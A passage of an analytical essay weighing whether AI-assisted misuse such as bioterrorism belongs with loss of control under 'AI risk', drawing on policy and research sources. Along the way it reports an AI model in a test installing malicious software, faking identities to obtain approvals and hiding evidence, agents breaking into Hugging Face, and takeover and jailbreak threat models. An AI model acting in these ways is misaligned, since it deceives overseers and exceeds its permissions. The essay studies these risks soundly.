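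2. Decisions about AI can substantially lower the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic.
3. So the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic is an AI risk.

The Center for AI Safety recommends that developers remove biological capabilities from general-purpose systems, offer dangerous systems only through cloud services that check who their customers are, and prove that a model poses minimal risk before releasing it openly. These are all decisions about AI, which is why someone might find this argument persuasive.

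How much they would lower the risk is less clear. The safeguards that cut the risk by about two-thirds in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey included screening orders for synthetic genetic material, which isn't a decision about AI. The available measures also depend on whether a company has published its model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists what a company can do while it hosts its own model: train it to refuse, monitor conversations, restrict access and fix weaknesses quickly. After the weights are published, most of these measures are largely infeasible, and users can train the refusals away.

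Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data. The institute, a British government body that tests powerful AI models, tried this on openly available protein models. According to its *Updates on AISI's work*, filtering was effective and selective, but its effects might not survive further training by users. So decisions about AI can probably lower the risk a good deal if developers make them before release.

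An AI's refusal can prevent an attack only if the AI's help would have mattered. It could stop an attack that needed decisive help, and perhaps a delegated attack, but not one that relied on substitutable help. This supports the argument, because it divides the test cases roughly where most people would.

The rule in premise 1 is harder to defend, because AI could also reduce risks that it did nothing to create. In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for a national AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect and track biological threats, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the lab works well, it might detect natural epidemics and attacks by people who never used AI. A decision about AI would then have lowered both risks, so both would be AI risks under the rule, and a definition that includes attacks carried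 out without AI is useless.

A defender could reply that a reduction counts only if it removes risk that AI had added. Under this narrower rule, a risk is an AI risk if AI raises it and decisions about AI can undo the increase. The rule excludes natural epidemics and attacks carried out without AI, but still includes attacks in which AI's help was decisive.

The worsened outbreak shows that the narrower rule needs a baseline. If a health agency replaced its epidemiologists with an AI monitoring system, and the system missed an outbreak they would have caught, AI raised the risk. If the agency had no epidemiologists to replace, the system only failed to lower the risk.

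A bigger difficulty is that the rule now depends mostly on AI's contribution and very little on preventability. Suppose a company publishes a model that can give attackers decisive help, and thousands of people download it. No later decision about AI could lower the risk much, but it would be odd to say that the danger had therefore stopped being an AI risk. The prevention argument is thus much better at showing who should act than at showing what counts as an AI risk. AI companies can do things about an AI-assisted pandemic that no health agency can, which is a good reason for them to act whether or not such a pandemic counts as an AI catastrophe.

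### The shared-source argument

1. The general capabilities that make an AI system useful to attackers also make it dangerous if it escapes control.
2. The same evaluations, access limits and security measures reduce both dangers.
3. Dangers with a common source and common remedies belong in one category.
4. So if loss of control is an AI risk, misuse is one too.

The AI Security Institute deals with both dangers. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect the institute's focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. These read like misuses, but Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in his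 statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), he warned that risks might come from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious people.

The institute's *Our Research Agenda* names six areas of risk. One is "dual-use science", which includes the misuse of AI systems that are good at scientific work. Another, "autonomous systems", groups misuse that escalates out of control with harmful action by AI without meaningful human oversight. Ministers have since taken a similar approach to legislation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that they intend to amend a single cybersecurity bill to protect organisations from both loss of control and AI-powered threats.

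There is decent evidence that misuse and uncontrolled AI draw on the same capabilities. The research agenda includes tests, planned jointly for the autonomy and cybersecurity teams, of whether an AI system could break into a developer's infrastructure and copy out a model's weights. A system with that skill could work for a thief or act on its own. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours of Advanced AI* describes a test of Anthropic's model Mythos. Without being specifically told to, the model reportedly tried to install malicious software, created fake identities to get people to approve its actions and rewrote files to hide the evidence. That behaviour is relevant both to people worried about criminals and to people worried about uncontrolled AI.

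The claim is weaker for biology, because some of the relevant systems aren't general. BlueDot Impact, which teaches a course on AI risk, quotes the biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink, who expects language models to lower the barriers to biological misuse, while specialised biological design tools could make the worst possible pathogens worse. A model that only predicts the properties of proteins might help an attacker, but it is very unlikely to escape human control.

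Each danger also requires more than capability. Loss of control requires a harmful propensity and an opportunity, while misuse requires a system that will follow an attacker's instructions. A perfectly obedient system would be unlikely to act against its users' wishes, but it would do whatever an attacker asked. Training a system to be more obedient could therefore reduce the risk of loss of control but increase the risk of misuse, unless the developer also teaches it when to refuse.

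Misuse and loss of control may also share a remedy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) comes from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation best known for warning that advanced AI could escape control and kill everyone. Barnett and Scher argue that the spread of powerful AI worsens both dangers, because it gives terrorists access to the technology and enables more groups to do frontier development, which makes a coordinated pause harder. If they are right, keeping powerful models away from most people would help reduce both.

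Yet their own ratings of four strategies for governing AI show how far the dangers can come apart:

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse |
|---|---|---|
| An international halt to frontier AI | Low | Low |
| A US government project to build advanced AI first | High | Low |
| Private development with light regulation | High | High |
| A standoff in which states threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects | Mid | Low |

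These judgements come from two researchers who openly favour the halt, but the second row is still useful. A secretive government project could keep its systems away from terrorists, but it would be racing to build something its own staff might not be able to control. Limiting access would reduce the risk of misuse almost as much as it could and leave the risk of losing control high.

The AI Security Institute also concedes that some safeguards serve only one purpose, writing that "misuse safeguards are not designed to resist intentional subversion by misaligned AIs". A filter that spots suspicious questions from users may be useless against an AI system that is trying to get round it. The institute therefore has one team for misuse safeguards and two separate teams, control and alignment, for loss of control.

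A supporter could fairly answer that risks can belong to the same category without sharing every remedy. Some remedies do overlap. The institute includes monitoring among its measures against both dangers, and the Center for AI Safety recommends removing dangerous capabilities under both malicious use and rogue AIs. Good security also keeps thieves from stealing a model and may help keep the model from copying itself elsewhere.

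However, an AI-assisted pandemic also shares many remedies with a natural one, including vaccines, hospitals and early detection. By premise 3, it would belong with natural pandemics at least as much as with loss of control. Supporters of the argument can accept this and put it in both categories, but then the argument gives no reason to think of it as mainly an AI risk.

The institute's remit doesn't add much support either. According to its agenda, the institute chooses its subjects by how severe the harm could be, how much the most advanced AI makes it worse, and whether a government research body is best placed to develop solutions. These are sensible criteria for dividing up work, and they suggest that it is practical to study misuse and loss of control together. But the institute also studies fraud, so it can't be relying on a deep similarity among its subjects.

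### The completeness argument

1. Anyone deciding whether to build or release an AI system should weigh all the expected harm that the decision adds, whoever intends it.
2. Some of that harm comes from misuse.
3. So an estimate of AI risk that leaves out misuse will mislead the person deciding.
4. So AI risk should include misuse.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, comes close to this in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He compares powerful AI to a new country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every one the rest of the world takes. He then asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

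The first item on Amodei's list, "Autonomy risks", concerns whether the country is hostile. In the second, "Misuse for destruction", he supposes that the country "follows instructions" and so might work for someone who wants to do damage. An adviser who reported only that the country had no hostile intentions would have missed much of the danger. The Washington Times (2026) reports that bioterrorism is among Amodei's concerns.

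An invented example shows how large the omission can be. Suppose that releasing a model raises the annual chance of an AI-assisted pandemic by 0.1 percentage points and the annual chance of an AI-initiated one by 0.02 points, and that either would kill 3 million people. The expected additional deaths per year are

0.001 × 3,000,000 + 0.0002 × 3,000,000 = 3,000 + 600 = 3,600

A developer who counted only loss of control would put the figure at 600, a sixth of the total. If the model would also help health agencies save 1,000 people a year, releasing it would still result in a net loss of 2,600 lives, but this developer would think it saved 400.

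Premise 1 is about expected harm, and the 3,000 people would die whoever was to blame. One could still object to the phrase "whoever intends it" on the grounds that free and deliberate attackers are to blame for their own acts, so perhaps the developer needn't answer for those deaths. Someone who thinks that enabling harm is less wrong than doing it could reasonably give the deaths less weight in the decision, but it is hard to see how the right weight could be zero.

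The word "adds" causes more difficulty. As with the two equally helpful chatbots, releasing a second model may add no misuse if the first is already available. The completeness argument therefore works better for regulators, who can consider all such models together, than for a company that releases its model after others have.

In *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, Vold and Harris (2021) use a similar test to decide what to study. They are interested in scenarios where the use or misuse of AI plays a "sine qua non role", which amounts to the but-for test. They examine three reasons to think AI is an existential threat: the difficulty of controlling it, an arms race between its developers, and its weaponisation. One of their examples of weaponisation is a person instructing an AI system to invent a deadly airborne virus.

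Counting only loss of control as AI risk could also exclude much of what AI researchers worry about. Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* starts from a 2019 survey in which, going by the medians, researchers assigned around 40% of the probability to war, misuse and an "other" category combined. The respondents had little confidence in their answers (a median of 2 on a scale up to 7), but the results suggest that takeover by a misaligned system was only part of their concern, even before chatbots were widely used.

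These arguments strongly support giving a full account of the harm, but premise 4 requires a single category. Barnett and Scher show that a full account is possible without one. They judge every strategy by four dangers: loss of control, misuse, war between great powers, and the permanent entrenchment of bad values or authoritarian rule. Misuse has its own column and counts fully towards their verdict, though they use "risks from AI systems themselves" to mean only loss of control. That narrower phrase would not lead anyone reading their comparison to overlook bioweapons.

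If everything relevant to a release decision is an AI risk, the term also covers harms that few people have in mind when they talk about catastrophic AI risk, such as job losses or pollution from the power stations that supply data centres. The term is then too broad to be of much use.

The best reply is a practical one, that the label affects who is asked to assess a risk. If a company has an "AI risk" team and everybody takes the phrase to mean loss of control, the team may never estimate the 3,000 deaths, and the biosecurity specialists who could may work for another organisation that has no say in the release. In such a company the broader label would save lives. But this depends on how the company is organised, and a manager could solve the problem equally well by requiring a separate estimate of misuse.

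The separate estimate can be useful even when the release decision depends only on the total. Two models might each add 3,600 expected deaths, one almost entirely through attackers and the other almost entirely through its own uncontrolled actions. The two models would need quite different precautions, and a developer who saw only the total wouldn't know which to take.

### The precedent argument

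1. When people assess other technologies, they include the harm that people do with them deliberately.
2. AI resembles those technologies in the relevant respects.
3. So people who assess AI should include deliberate harm too.

Martin gives a historical reason: "Wars have historically been a major route for new technologies to prove destructive." An assessment of nuclear technology that covered reactor accidents but left out bombs would be absurd. The combustion engine is a less obvious example. BlueDot Impact quotes the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who lists its risks as "urban sprawl, blitzkrieg offensive warfare, strategic bombers, and climate change". Half of these are ways of using engines to kill people on purpose. Engines are a better comparison for AI than bombs are, because engines and AI systems both have many peaceful uses.

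The obvious objection is that usage varies with the technology. People usually count murders as gun deaths, but they wouldn't class a stabbing as a cutlery accident. Aviation uses *safety* for crashes and *security* for hijackings and bombs. Official injury statistics follow their own rules. Usage also varies with the speaker's purpose, since a gun-control campaigner and someone writing a gun-cleaning manual will mean different things by "the dangers of guns".

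A defender could look for a pattern behind the variation. People seem readier to count deliberate harm among a technology's risks when the technology makes that harm much easier or much worse. Guns do this for murder and nuclear weapons do it for war, but a kitchen knife has many substitutes. On this view, misuse is more clearly an AI risk when the AI's help is decisive than when other sources could replace it. The pattern is plausible, but it rests on a handful of examples, and someone with a different purpose could choose others.

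Premise 2, the resemblance between AI and older technologies, can also count against the conclusion, because the more AI resembles other technologies, the easier it is to argue that AI-assisted terrorism is ordinary terrorism rather than an AI risk. Vold and Harris say that the weaponisation threats they discuss are "not particularly unique to AI", because people can turn many technologies into weapons, whereas the problem of controlling an intelligent system didn't exist before people began to build them. They give weaponisation less space for that reason. BlueDot Impact likewise describes bioterrorism as one of the "long-running catastrophic risks" that AI could make worse, and teaches "more novel risks from AI" elsewhere in its course.

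*Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), from the American national security think tank CNAS, includes AI-accelerated production of biological weapons among possible AI catastrophes. It also says that many catastrophic AI risks are variants of dangers that the US government already treats as priorities. These claims are consistent, because a technology's risks don't have to be new in kind. Air forces had destroyed cities with ordinary bombs before nuclear weapons existed, but the bombing of cities still counts as a risk of nuclear weapons because they made it easier.

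Vold and Harris also concede that misuse is likely to be an indirect existential risk, with AI "just one link in the causal chain, perhaps even a distal one". But they conclude the same about the control problem, because in the scenarios they examine an AI system doesn't directly kill the whole population. On their analysis, anyone who excludes misuse because AI acts only indirectly would also have to exclude much of loss of control.

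Dafoe's example of the combustion engine shows a limit of these precedents, because nobody calls the fall of France in 1940 a combustion-engine catastrophe. Blitzkrieg does belong on his list of effects that nobody in the 1800s could easily have predicted. The engine probably passes the but-for test as well, since Germany's rapid advance through France depended on tanks, trucks and aircraft.

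## The arguments for keeping misuse separate

People who want to keep misuse out of AI risk can argue that the term "AI catastrophe" is coming to cover too much. Combustion engines had a part in almost every major war of the last hundred years, so a list of "engine catastrophes" would include nearly all of them. Other arguments are that most defences against a pandemic lie outside the AI industry, that an AI system beyond human control would be a different kind of opponent from a terrorist, and that work against one danger can make the other worse.

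Most of the writers who make these points are arguing about research or policy rather than about what counts as an AI risk, so the numbered premises below include steps they haven't taken.

### A term that covers everything

1. If AI's help is enough to make a catastrophe an AI catastrophe, then every catastrophe in which AI helped is one.
2. People will soon use AI for most kinds of work, including the work that goes into an attack.
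3. So nearly every catastrophe will be an AI catastrophe.
4. A term that applies to nearly everything sorts nothing.
5. So misuse, in which AI only helps, should stay out of AI risk.

The second premise seems true. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call AI a general-purpose tool with "some usefulness for almost all knowledge work". If they are right, real attacks that involve no AI will become rare. Even a group that read the AI-written summary at the top of its search results would have used AI.

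One reply is to require a minimum contribution from AI. A but-for test would count any attack that could not have happened without AI, but that includes attacks in which the attacker needed a chatbot only to translate a document. California's lawmakers addressed that problem by requiring expert-level assistance, which leaves a court to decide who counts as an expert.

A numerical threshold would look more exact. The most natural one is probably an attributable share of one half, which AI passes when it has more than doubled the risk. If AI prevented no attacks, a randomly chosen attack would then more likely than not have depended on it. But the share depends on many things besides the AI system. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, safeguards cut it from 76% to 25%, so a pandemic caused by a group that got the same help from AI would count as an AI catastrophe in a world without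 those safeguards but not in a world with them.

The threshold also requires an estimate of the risk without AI, which will get harder to make. If laboratories trained their staff with AI and students learned biology from it for twenty years, nobody could observe what attackers can do without AI. An analyst would have to imagine a world in which the same people had learned in some other way. Premise 2 is therefore a problem even for someone who has adopted a threshold, because wider use of AI makes it harder to tell which catastrophes meet the threshold.

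An arbitrary line can still be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that policymakers who wanted to regulate models by the computing power used in training settled on 10²⁶ operations "rather arbitrarily". They may well be right, but a law that uses this threshold still gives a clear answer for models far above or below it. Similarly, even if it's unclear exactly where a small contribution becomes a large one, decisive help is clearly large and translating an email is clearly small. The first four premises show only that trivial help shouldn't count, not that misuse should be left out altogether.

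Some philosophers favor a very broad term. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that research belongs to AI safety if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Their definition covers biased algorithms and invasions of privacy as well as large-scale terrorism. They want people to judge each effort on its merits without first asking whether it belongs to the field, so premise 4 would not trouble them.

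Their definition, though, sorts research projects by their aim. Wastewater monitoring would count as AI safety work if a health agency set it up to catch AI-assisted attacks, but not if the agency set up the same equipment to catch natural epidemics. That may be acceptable for deciding who attends a conference, but it doesn't help classify a pandemic that has already happened.

### Defences outside the model

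1. Whether a use of AI does harm depends on its context, which the model usually can't see.
2. So a model that refused every harmful request would have to refuse a great many harmless ones too.
3. So the main defences against misuse have to be somewhere else, which for pandemics means biosecurity and public health.
4. A risk belongs to the field that has the main defences against it.
5. So the AI-assisted pandemic belongs to biosecurity.

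Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue for the first three steps. Their clearest example is phishing, in which a criminal sends emails that trick people into giving up passwords. Such an email may say only that a deadline is close and that the reader should follow a link. The harmful part is the web page behind the link, which the model doesn't have access to when it writes the email, so it would have to stop writing emails altogether to avoid writing phishing emails.

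They think biology is much the same. Most of what an attacker would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so a model that could be relied on never to help a bioterrorist would have to refuse all bioengineering requests. They also thought that the relevant information was easy to find online and that the hard part was the practical work that follows. They wrote this in 2024, before models began to outscore virologists on laboratory troubleshooting, but the 2025 trial with novices suggests they were largely right about the practical work at that time.

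Their example of disinformation applies to the worsened outbreak. They cite research finding that true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories, then add the misleading context by hand.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Some content, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, is harmful however it is used, so a model should refuse to produce it. An open request for help with a biological weapon seems closer to this exception than to the phishing email, but a careful attacker wouldn't ask openly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor also grant that training models to refuse "can create friction against casual threat actors".

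Cullen O'Keefe replied to the first essay in May 2024 with *AI safety is sometimes a model property*. He agreed with many of its points but thought that some safety measures belong in the model, some in the system built around it and some in the setting where people use it. He considered blanket statements for or against any of these places unhelpful. His reply corrects the essay's emphasis more than it refutes the essay, since Narayanan and Kapoor had said themselves that aligning models isn't useless.

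A more serious weakness is that "outside the model" covers two very different places. One is the world of laboratories, suppliers and hospitals. The other is the AI company's own monitoring team. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a company which hosts its model can look back over hundreds of requests from one account, which tells it far more about a user's purpose than any single request would. They call this a far easier technical problem than building safety into the model, and they want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. If that is one of the main defences, then part of the defence against AI-assisted pandemics is in the AI industry after all. (They add that analysts can sometimes use an attack that has already taken place as evidence of intent. In a pandemic that would come too late.)

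Premise 4 has a worse problem. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that the primary defence against misalignment also lies downstream, in measures such as better cybersecurity and stronger protection for critical infrastructure. If they are right, and a risk belongs to whichever field has the main defences against it, then loss of control isn't an AI risk either. Few people who want to separate misuse from misalignment would accept that. Their argument is a good one about where to spend money, but it can't justify excluding misuse from AI risk while keeping loss of control.

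The downstream defences also may not be ready. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of synthetic biology orders, tracking of access to dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts look for gaps in these controls. But they call governments' record on this kind of resilience "underwhelming" and say the US federal government isn't known for competence at the tasks involved.

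They conclude that governments should get better at those tasks. They argue that restricting AI models gives only a few months of protection before openly available models catch up. Someone who expected governments not to improve could accept all their facts and still put more weight on restricting models, since a few months of protection is worth more when there are no other safeguards. A report from Harvard's Belfer Center recommends that licensed private auditors enforce biosecurity safeguards built into the most advanced models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safeguards that can be applied by both the makers of such models and "downstream developers". By "downstream" it means companies that build products on the models, which is not how Narayanan and Kapoor use the word.

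Defences can be put in both of these places. Suppose that refusals and monitoring stop half of would-be attackers, and that screening by suppliers stops 80% of the rest. Out of 100 attackers, 10 get through, compared with 20 if screening were the only defence. The real gain would probably be smaller, because people clever enough to get past the first barrier are more likely than average to get past the second.

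### A more capable opponent

1. An AI system that escaped control might be more capable than the people trying to stop it.
2. If it took over, people might never regain control.
3. Misuse has human culprits, and the survivors can stop them and rebuild.
4. Dangers that differ this much in the opponent and in the chance of recovery need separate categories.
5. So misuse should have a category of its own.

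Scher and colleagues distinguish AI that stays a passive tool from AI that doesn't. They think a superintelligent system might wipe out humanity on purpose, for instance to stop people from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing goals that don't include human survival.

Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. They say that bans are usually not the best way to deal with a dangerous technology, but they justify this one by the unique danger of superintelligence. Someone who worried only about terrorists would be unlikely to propose such a strict limit. But they also expect a halt to work well against misuse, and hope that people who don't fear a takeover will support it for that reason.

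Some of their evidence also makes misuse harder to separate from loss of control. They argue that developers aren't on course to make superintelligence safe because developers haven't solved "far easier related problems". Their leading example is jailbreaks, the tricks by which users get a model to produce what its developer tried to prevent. Jailbreaks are a misuse problem, so if failure to stop them is evidence about loss of control, the two dangers share at least one technical difficulty.

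Premise 3 is the easiest part of the argument to challenge. Scher and colleagues' list of tool-like dangers that humanity can "probably survive" includes surveillance, propaganda and police-state oppression that lead to extreme concentrations of power. But people could survive such a regime and never escape it, and Grey and Segerie would count that as an existential catastrophe.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) take this possibility further in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They assume, as people who fear a takeover generally do, that an AGI would be capable of dominating humanity. If so, an obedient AGI could do it on behalf of whoever gave the orders. Misuse could then be as permanent as a takeover, and humanity would face an equally capable opponent.

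Severity and reversibility therefore cut across the distinction:

| | People can recover | People can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody wants the harm | Decisive help to a group that kills several million people | A ruler uses an obedient AGI to make a dictatorship permanent |
| Nobody wants the harm | The AI-initiated attack, if people can shut the system down | AI takeover |

Anyone who cares mainly about permanence should group the cases by column, which puts the AI-initiated attack with AI-assisted pandemics. Scher and colleagues could fairly answer that the two cells on the right are not equally likely, and that most misuse falls on the left. But a difference in probability wouldn't make misuse and loss of control different in kind.

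Part of the argument still holds. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that society has much more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Whether anyone misuses an AI system depends on who has access, what other resources they have, what they want and who is watching them. These factors make little difference once a sufficiently powerful system that aims to disempower humanity has escaped human control. They make an exception for a gradual takeover, in which people hand over control bit by bit, because institutions would have time to object. So a planner who expects a sudden takeover has reason to put nearly all the effort into prevention, while one who expects a pandemic can also invest in vaccines and hospitals.

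Narayanan and Kapoor agree that the two dangers differ, but they rank them in the opposite order. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they call catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They call a risk speculative when it isn't known whether the true risk is zero and further research could settle the matter. They compare this to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and more measurements resolved the question. The risk of nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement today could reveal whether a war will happen.

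They doubt the risk because organisations test systems on minor tasks before trusting them with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch them quickly would be switched off long before it ran a factory. However, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, so early stages aren't always harmless. The attack subsided within days, which is at least consistent with the sceptics' expectation that dangerous behaviour will appear before a system gets real power.

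Scher and colleagues say they worry most about takeover. Narayanan and Kapoor say they are more concerned about "risks that arise from people using AI for their own ends", and terrorism is their first example. Neither side dismisses the other's danger as a distraction. But Narayanan and Kapoor's statement supports pandemic work less than it seems to, because they think that the most common of these risks is ordinary commercial exploitation, and that if AI is a normal technology, inequality, job losses and the erosion of social trust matter far more than any of the catastrophes.

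### When one remedy feeds the other danger

1. A misaligned AGI might take power from humanity.
2. An aligned AGI does what some group of people want, so those people might misuse it.
3. Catastrophic misuse needs a fairly well-aligned system, because nobody can carry out a long plan with a system that won't follow it.
4. Some techniques that make AI systems better aligned also make them easier to direct towards harm.
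5. So some work against loss of control increases the risk of misuse.
6. Fields whose remedies conflict should remain separate.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue for the first five of these, with many qualifications. They use "aligned" narrowly, to describe a system that tries to do what its designers or users want. The philosopher Simon Friederich argued that the danger follows from this definition alone, since a completely aligned AGI would do whatever its operators wanted. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung disagree, because the danger depends on whose goals the system shares. A system aligned with one company might harm everyone else, but if it were aligned with every being whose interests matter morally, there would be no one outside that group to harm.

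They conclude that only evidence about particular techniques can establish whether the trade-off exists. They also treat alignment as a matter of degree. At best, a partly aligned system might pose little risk of takeover and be too unreliable for an ambitious villain to use. At worst, it might be obedient enough to carry out one catastrophic act and still be liable to escape control.

A system is *statically* aligned if its goals match its operators' goals now, and *dynamically* aligned if its goals change as theirs do. Dynamic alignment protects better against takeover, because a statically aligned system's goals can later diverge from its operators' goals. But dynamic alignment also makes the system more useful to someone with a long-term criminal plan, or to a new owner.

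The techniques they examine raise the risk of misuse in different ways:

- *Learning from feedback:* people, or another AI system, compare a model's answers, and training moves the model towards the preferred ones. Developers typically use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty are also what an attacker needs.
- *Representation engineering:* researchers alter the activity inside a model directly, for example to make it more honest. The same method can make it less so.
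- *Corrigibility:* developers build a system so that they can correct its goals. Anyone who gains control of the system could then correct them too.

The techniques a person can exploit depend on their access to the model. Anybody with an account can try a jailbreak. Retraining a model requires permission to modify it, and changing its internal activity requires the model itself, which only the developer has unless someone steals or publishes it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote the inventors of constitutional AI, a feedback method, who admitted that it could make it easier to "train pernicious systems".

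Feedback training could raise or lower the risk of an AI-assisted pandemic, because it makes a chatbot more useful to attackers but also teaches it to refuse them. While the company hosts the model, the refusals may prevent more harm than the added helpfulness causes. If the company publishes the model's weights, users can train the refusals away and probably keep most of the helpfulness, so the feedback training may well increase the risk overall.

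Other approaches might avoid the problem. Research on *robustness* is meant to keep a system's behaviour steady when inputs are strange or hostile. It does not directly enable misuse, and success would make jailbreaks harder, although a robust system with bad goals would also be harder to correct. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose a programme of "worst-case AI safety" to find ways to prevent takeover without giving anyone finer control over what AI systems do. They expect most social measures, such as slowing the race between developers or requiring outside risk assessments, to reduce one danger without increasing the other.

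They call the whole matter "necessarily speculative". They looked at only a few techniques, and their subject is hypothetical AGI, though they think the same trade-off might exist for today's systems with less at stake. They also say that alignment could be worth pursuing even if it always made misuse more likely, depending on how large that increase was compared with the reduction in misalignment risk.

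In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor find a similar conflict in policy. They argue that containing a superintelligence would require central control over AI, while resilience against people who use AI for their own ends requires spreading power and often making AI more widely available. They call this tension "inescapable", which seems too strong for pandemics. If Barnett and Scher are right, restricting access to powerful AI would help against both takeover and terrorism. Openness may work better than restriction against monopoly but worse against a small group that wants to start an epidemic, even though both count as "misuse".

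Even where the conflict is real, premise 6 doesn't follow. Suppose a new technique lowers the annual chance of an AI-initiated pandemic from 0.10% to 0.04% but, by making systems more obedient, raises the chance of an AI-assisted one from 0.10% to 0.18%. A team responsible only for loss of control would adopt it, although the combined risk rises from 0.20% to 0.22%. If the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic rose only to 0.13%, a team responsible only for misuse would reject the technique, although the combined risk falls to 0.17%. Someone with both sets of figures could avoid both mistakes.

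So a trade-off is a reason to weigh the two dangers together while estimating each separately. Doctors weigh a heart drug's benefits against the damage it does to the kidneys, but they still consider heart disease and kidney disease separate illnesses.

### What to call it

In 2017 Lee Sharkey proposed that people worried about misaligned AI should say "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". He thought "AI risk" made listeners picture a hostile superintelligence, so sceptics dismissed the subject as science fiction even though many of them worried about smaller failures. The term "accidents" would put a household robot that cooks the cat on the same scale as a superintelligence with a badly designed goal, and would make it clear that the harm was unintended. An AI-assisted pandemic would not belong on that scale, because someone intends the harm. It would still be an AI risk in the wider sense,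 which Sharkey was content to keep.

Critics answered that "accident" makes people think of robots bumping into things. One objected that the word suggests a single lapse in a system that otherwise works, when people feared systems that do damage by working normally. Krueger later made a different complaint, that the word lets developers off too lightly, but both complaints are about what a listener is likely to infer.

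The term "AI safety" has since broadened. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) traces the change. In the 2000s the term mostly referred to controlling hypothetical AGI, and an influential 2016 research agenda was about accidents and treated security as a neighbouring field. By 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* used "safety" to include preventing AI from "being used for nefarious purposes". Lin and colleagues object that such broad usage obscures the difference between a system that fails and a person who attacks, and makes it harder to choose the right methods for each problem.

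Others complain that their own concern gets lost. Korzekwa (2023), in *Product safety is a poor model for AI governance*, writes that many otherwise careful policy proposals fail to confront "the technical and strategic realities of safely creating powerful AI". Unlike a faulty car, a sufficiently capable AI system might prevent its own recall. *AI Safety* (2024) raises the opposite concern, that a field aimed at visible harm may miss structural harm that its victims can't easily detect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini regret that many researchers already use "AI safety" mainly for catastrophic risks from future systems, which pushes work on bias and misinformation to the margins. These writers are probably describing different conversations, since the same phrase can hardly be both too broad and too narrow in one.

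Harding and Kirk-Giannini are right that the dispute has practical effects. The boundaries of a field influence which papers researchers read, whom they work with and whom officials invite as experts. A government that consulted AI safety experts might hear nothing about pandemics if "AI safety" meant only loss of control. With a definition that covered every harm from AI, it might invite ten experts and still not hear about takeover.

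Lin and colleagues propose to solve the problem by reserving *safety* for preventing unintended harm and *security* for resisting deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might garble the message, Alice can add a checksum, a short number calculated from the text, which Bob recalculates to see whether anything has changed. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, an eavesdropper who alters the message on purpose, because she can calculate a new one to match. To detect Eve's changes, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

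The analogy is clear, but it classifies hard cases poorly. Lin and colleagues group misaligned goals with software bugs, under safety. But an AI system that hid its intentions from its testers would behave much more like Eve than like noise, and simple checks would fail against it for the same reason they fail against Eve.

Decisive help from an AI fits the category of AI security no better. Lin and colleagues define AI security as an AI system's resilience against attacks on its own data, algorithms or operations. A group that tricked a chatbot into ignoring its safeguards would have attacked it in this sense. But if the chatbot had no safeguards and answered the group's questions, there would have been no attack on the system. It would have worked as built, and the harm would have fallen on people outside it. Lin and colleagues concede that misuse often lies at the intersection of safety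 and security.

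## Classifying by several dimensions instead of one label

A case that involves both safety and security is awkward to classify only if it has to go under one or the other. Health statisticians face a similar choice when somebody is shot dead, since the death could count as a gun death or as a homicide. They avoid choosing by recording both how the injury happened (the *mechanism*) and whether anyone intended it (the *intent*). A similar approach might work for an AI-assisted pandemic.

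### Gun deaths and homicides

American statisticians classify injury deaths with a grid called the *External Cause of Injury Mortality Matrix for ICD-10*. (ICD-10 is the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases, which supplies codes for causes of death.) The grid has a row for each mechanism, such as firearms, falls or drowning, and a column for each intent. A single code gives both the mechanism and the intent. For example, codes X93 to X95 are all firearm homicides.

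The extract below covers deaths in the United States in 2024. The numbers of firearm homicides and suicides come from *10 Leading Causes of Injury Deaths, United States, 2024*, a chart from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. The CDC also gives the total for suicides. The other figures come from Gramlich (2026), *What the data says about gun deaths in the U.S.*, a Pew Research Center summary of CDC data, or follow by simple arithmetic.

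| | Homicide | Suicide | Accident, law enforcement or undetermined | All intents |
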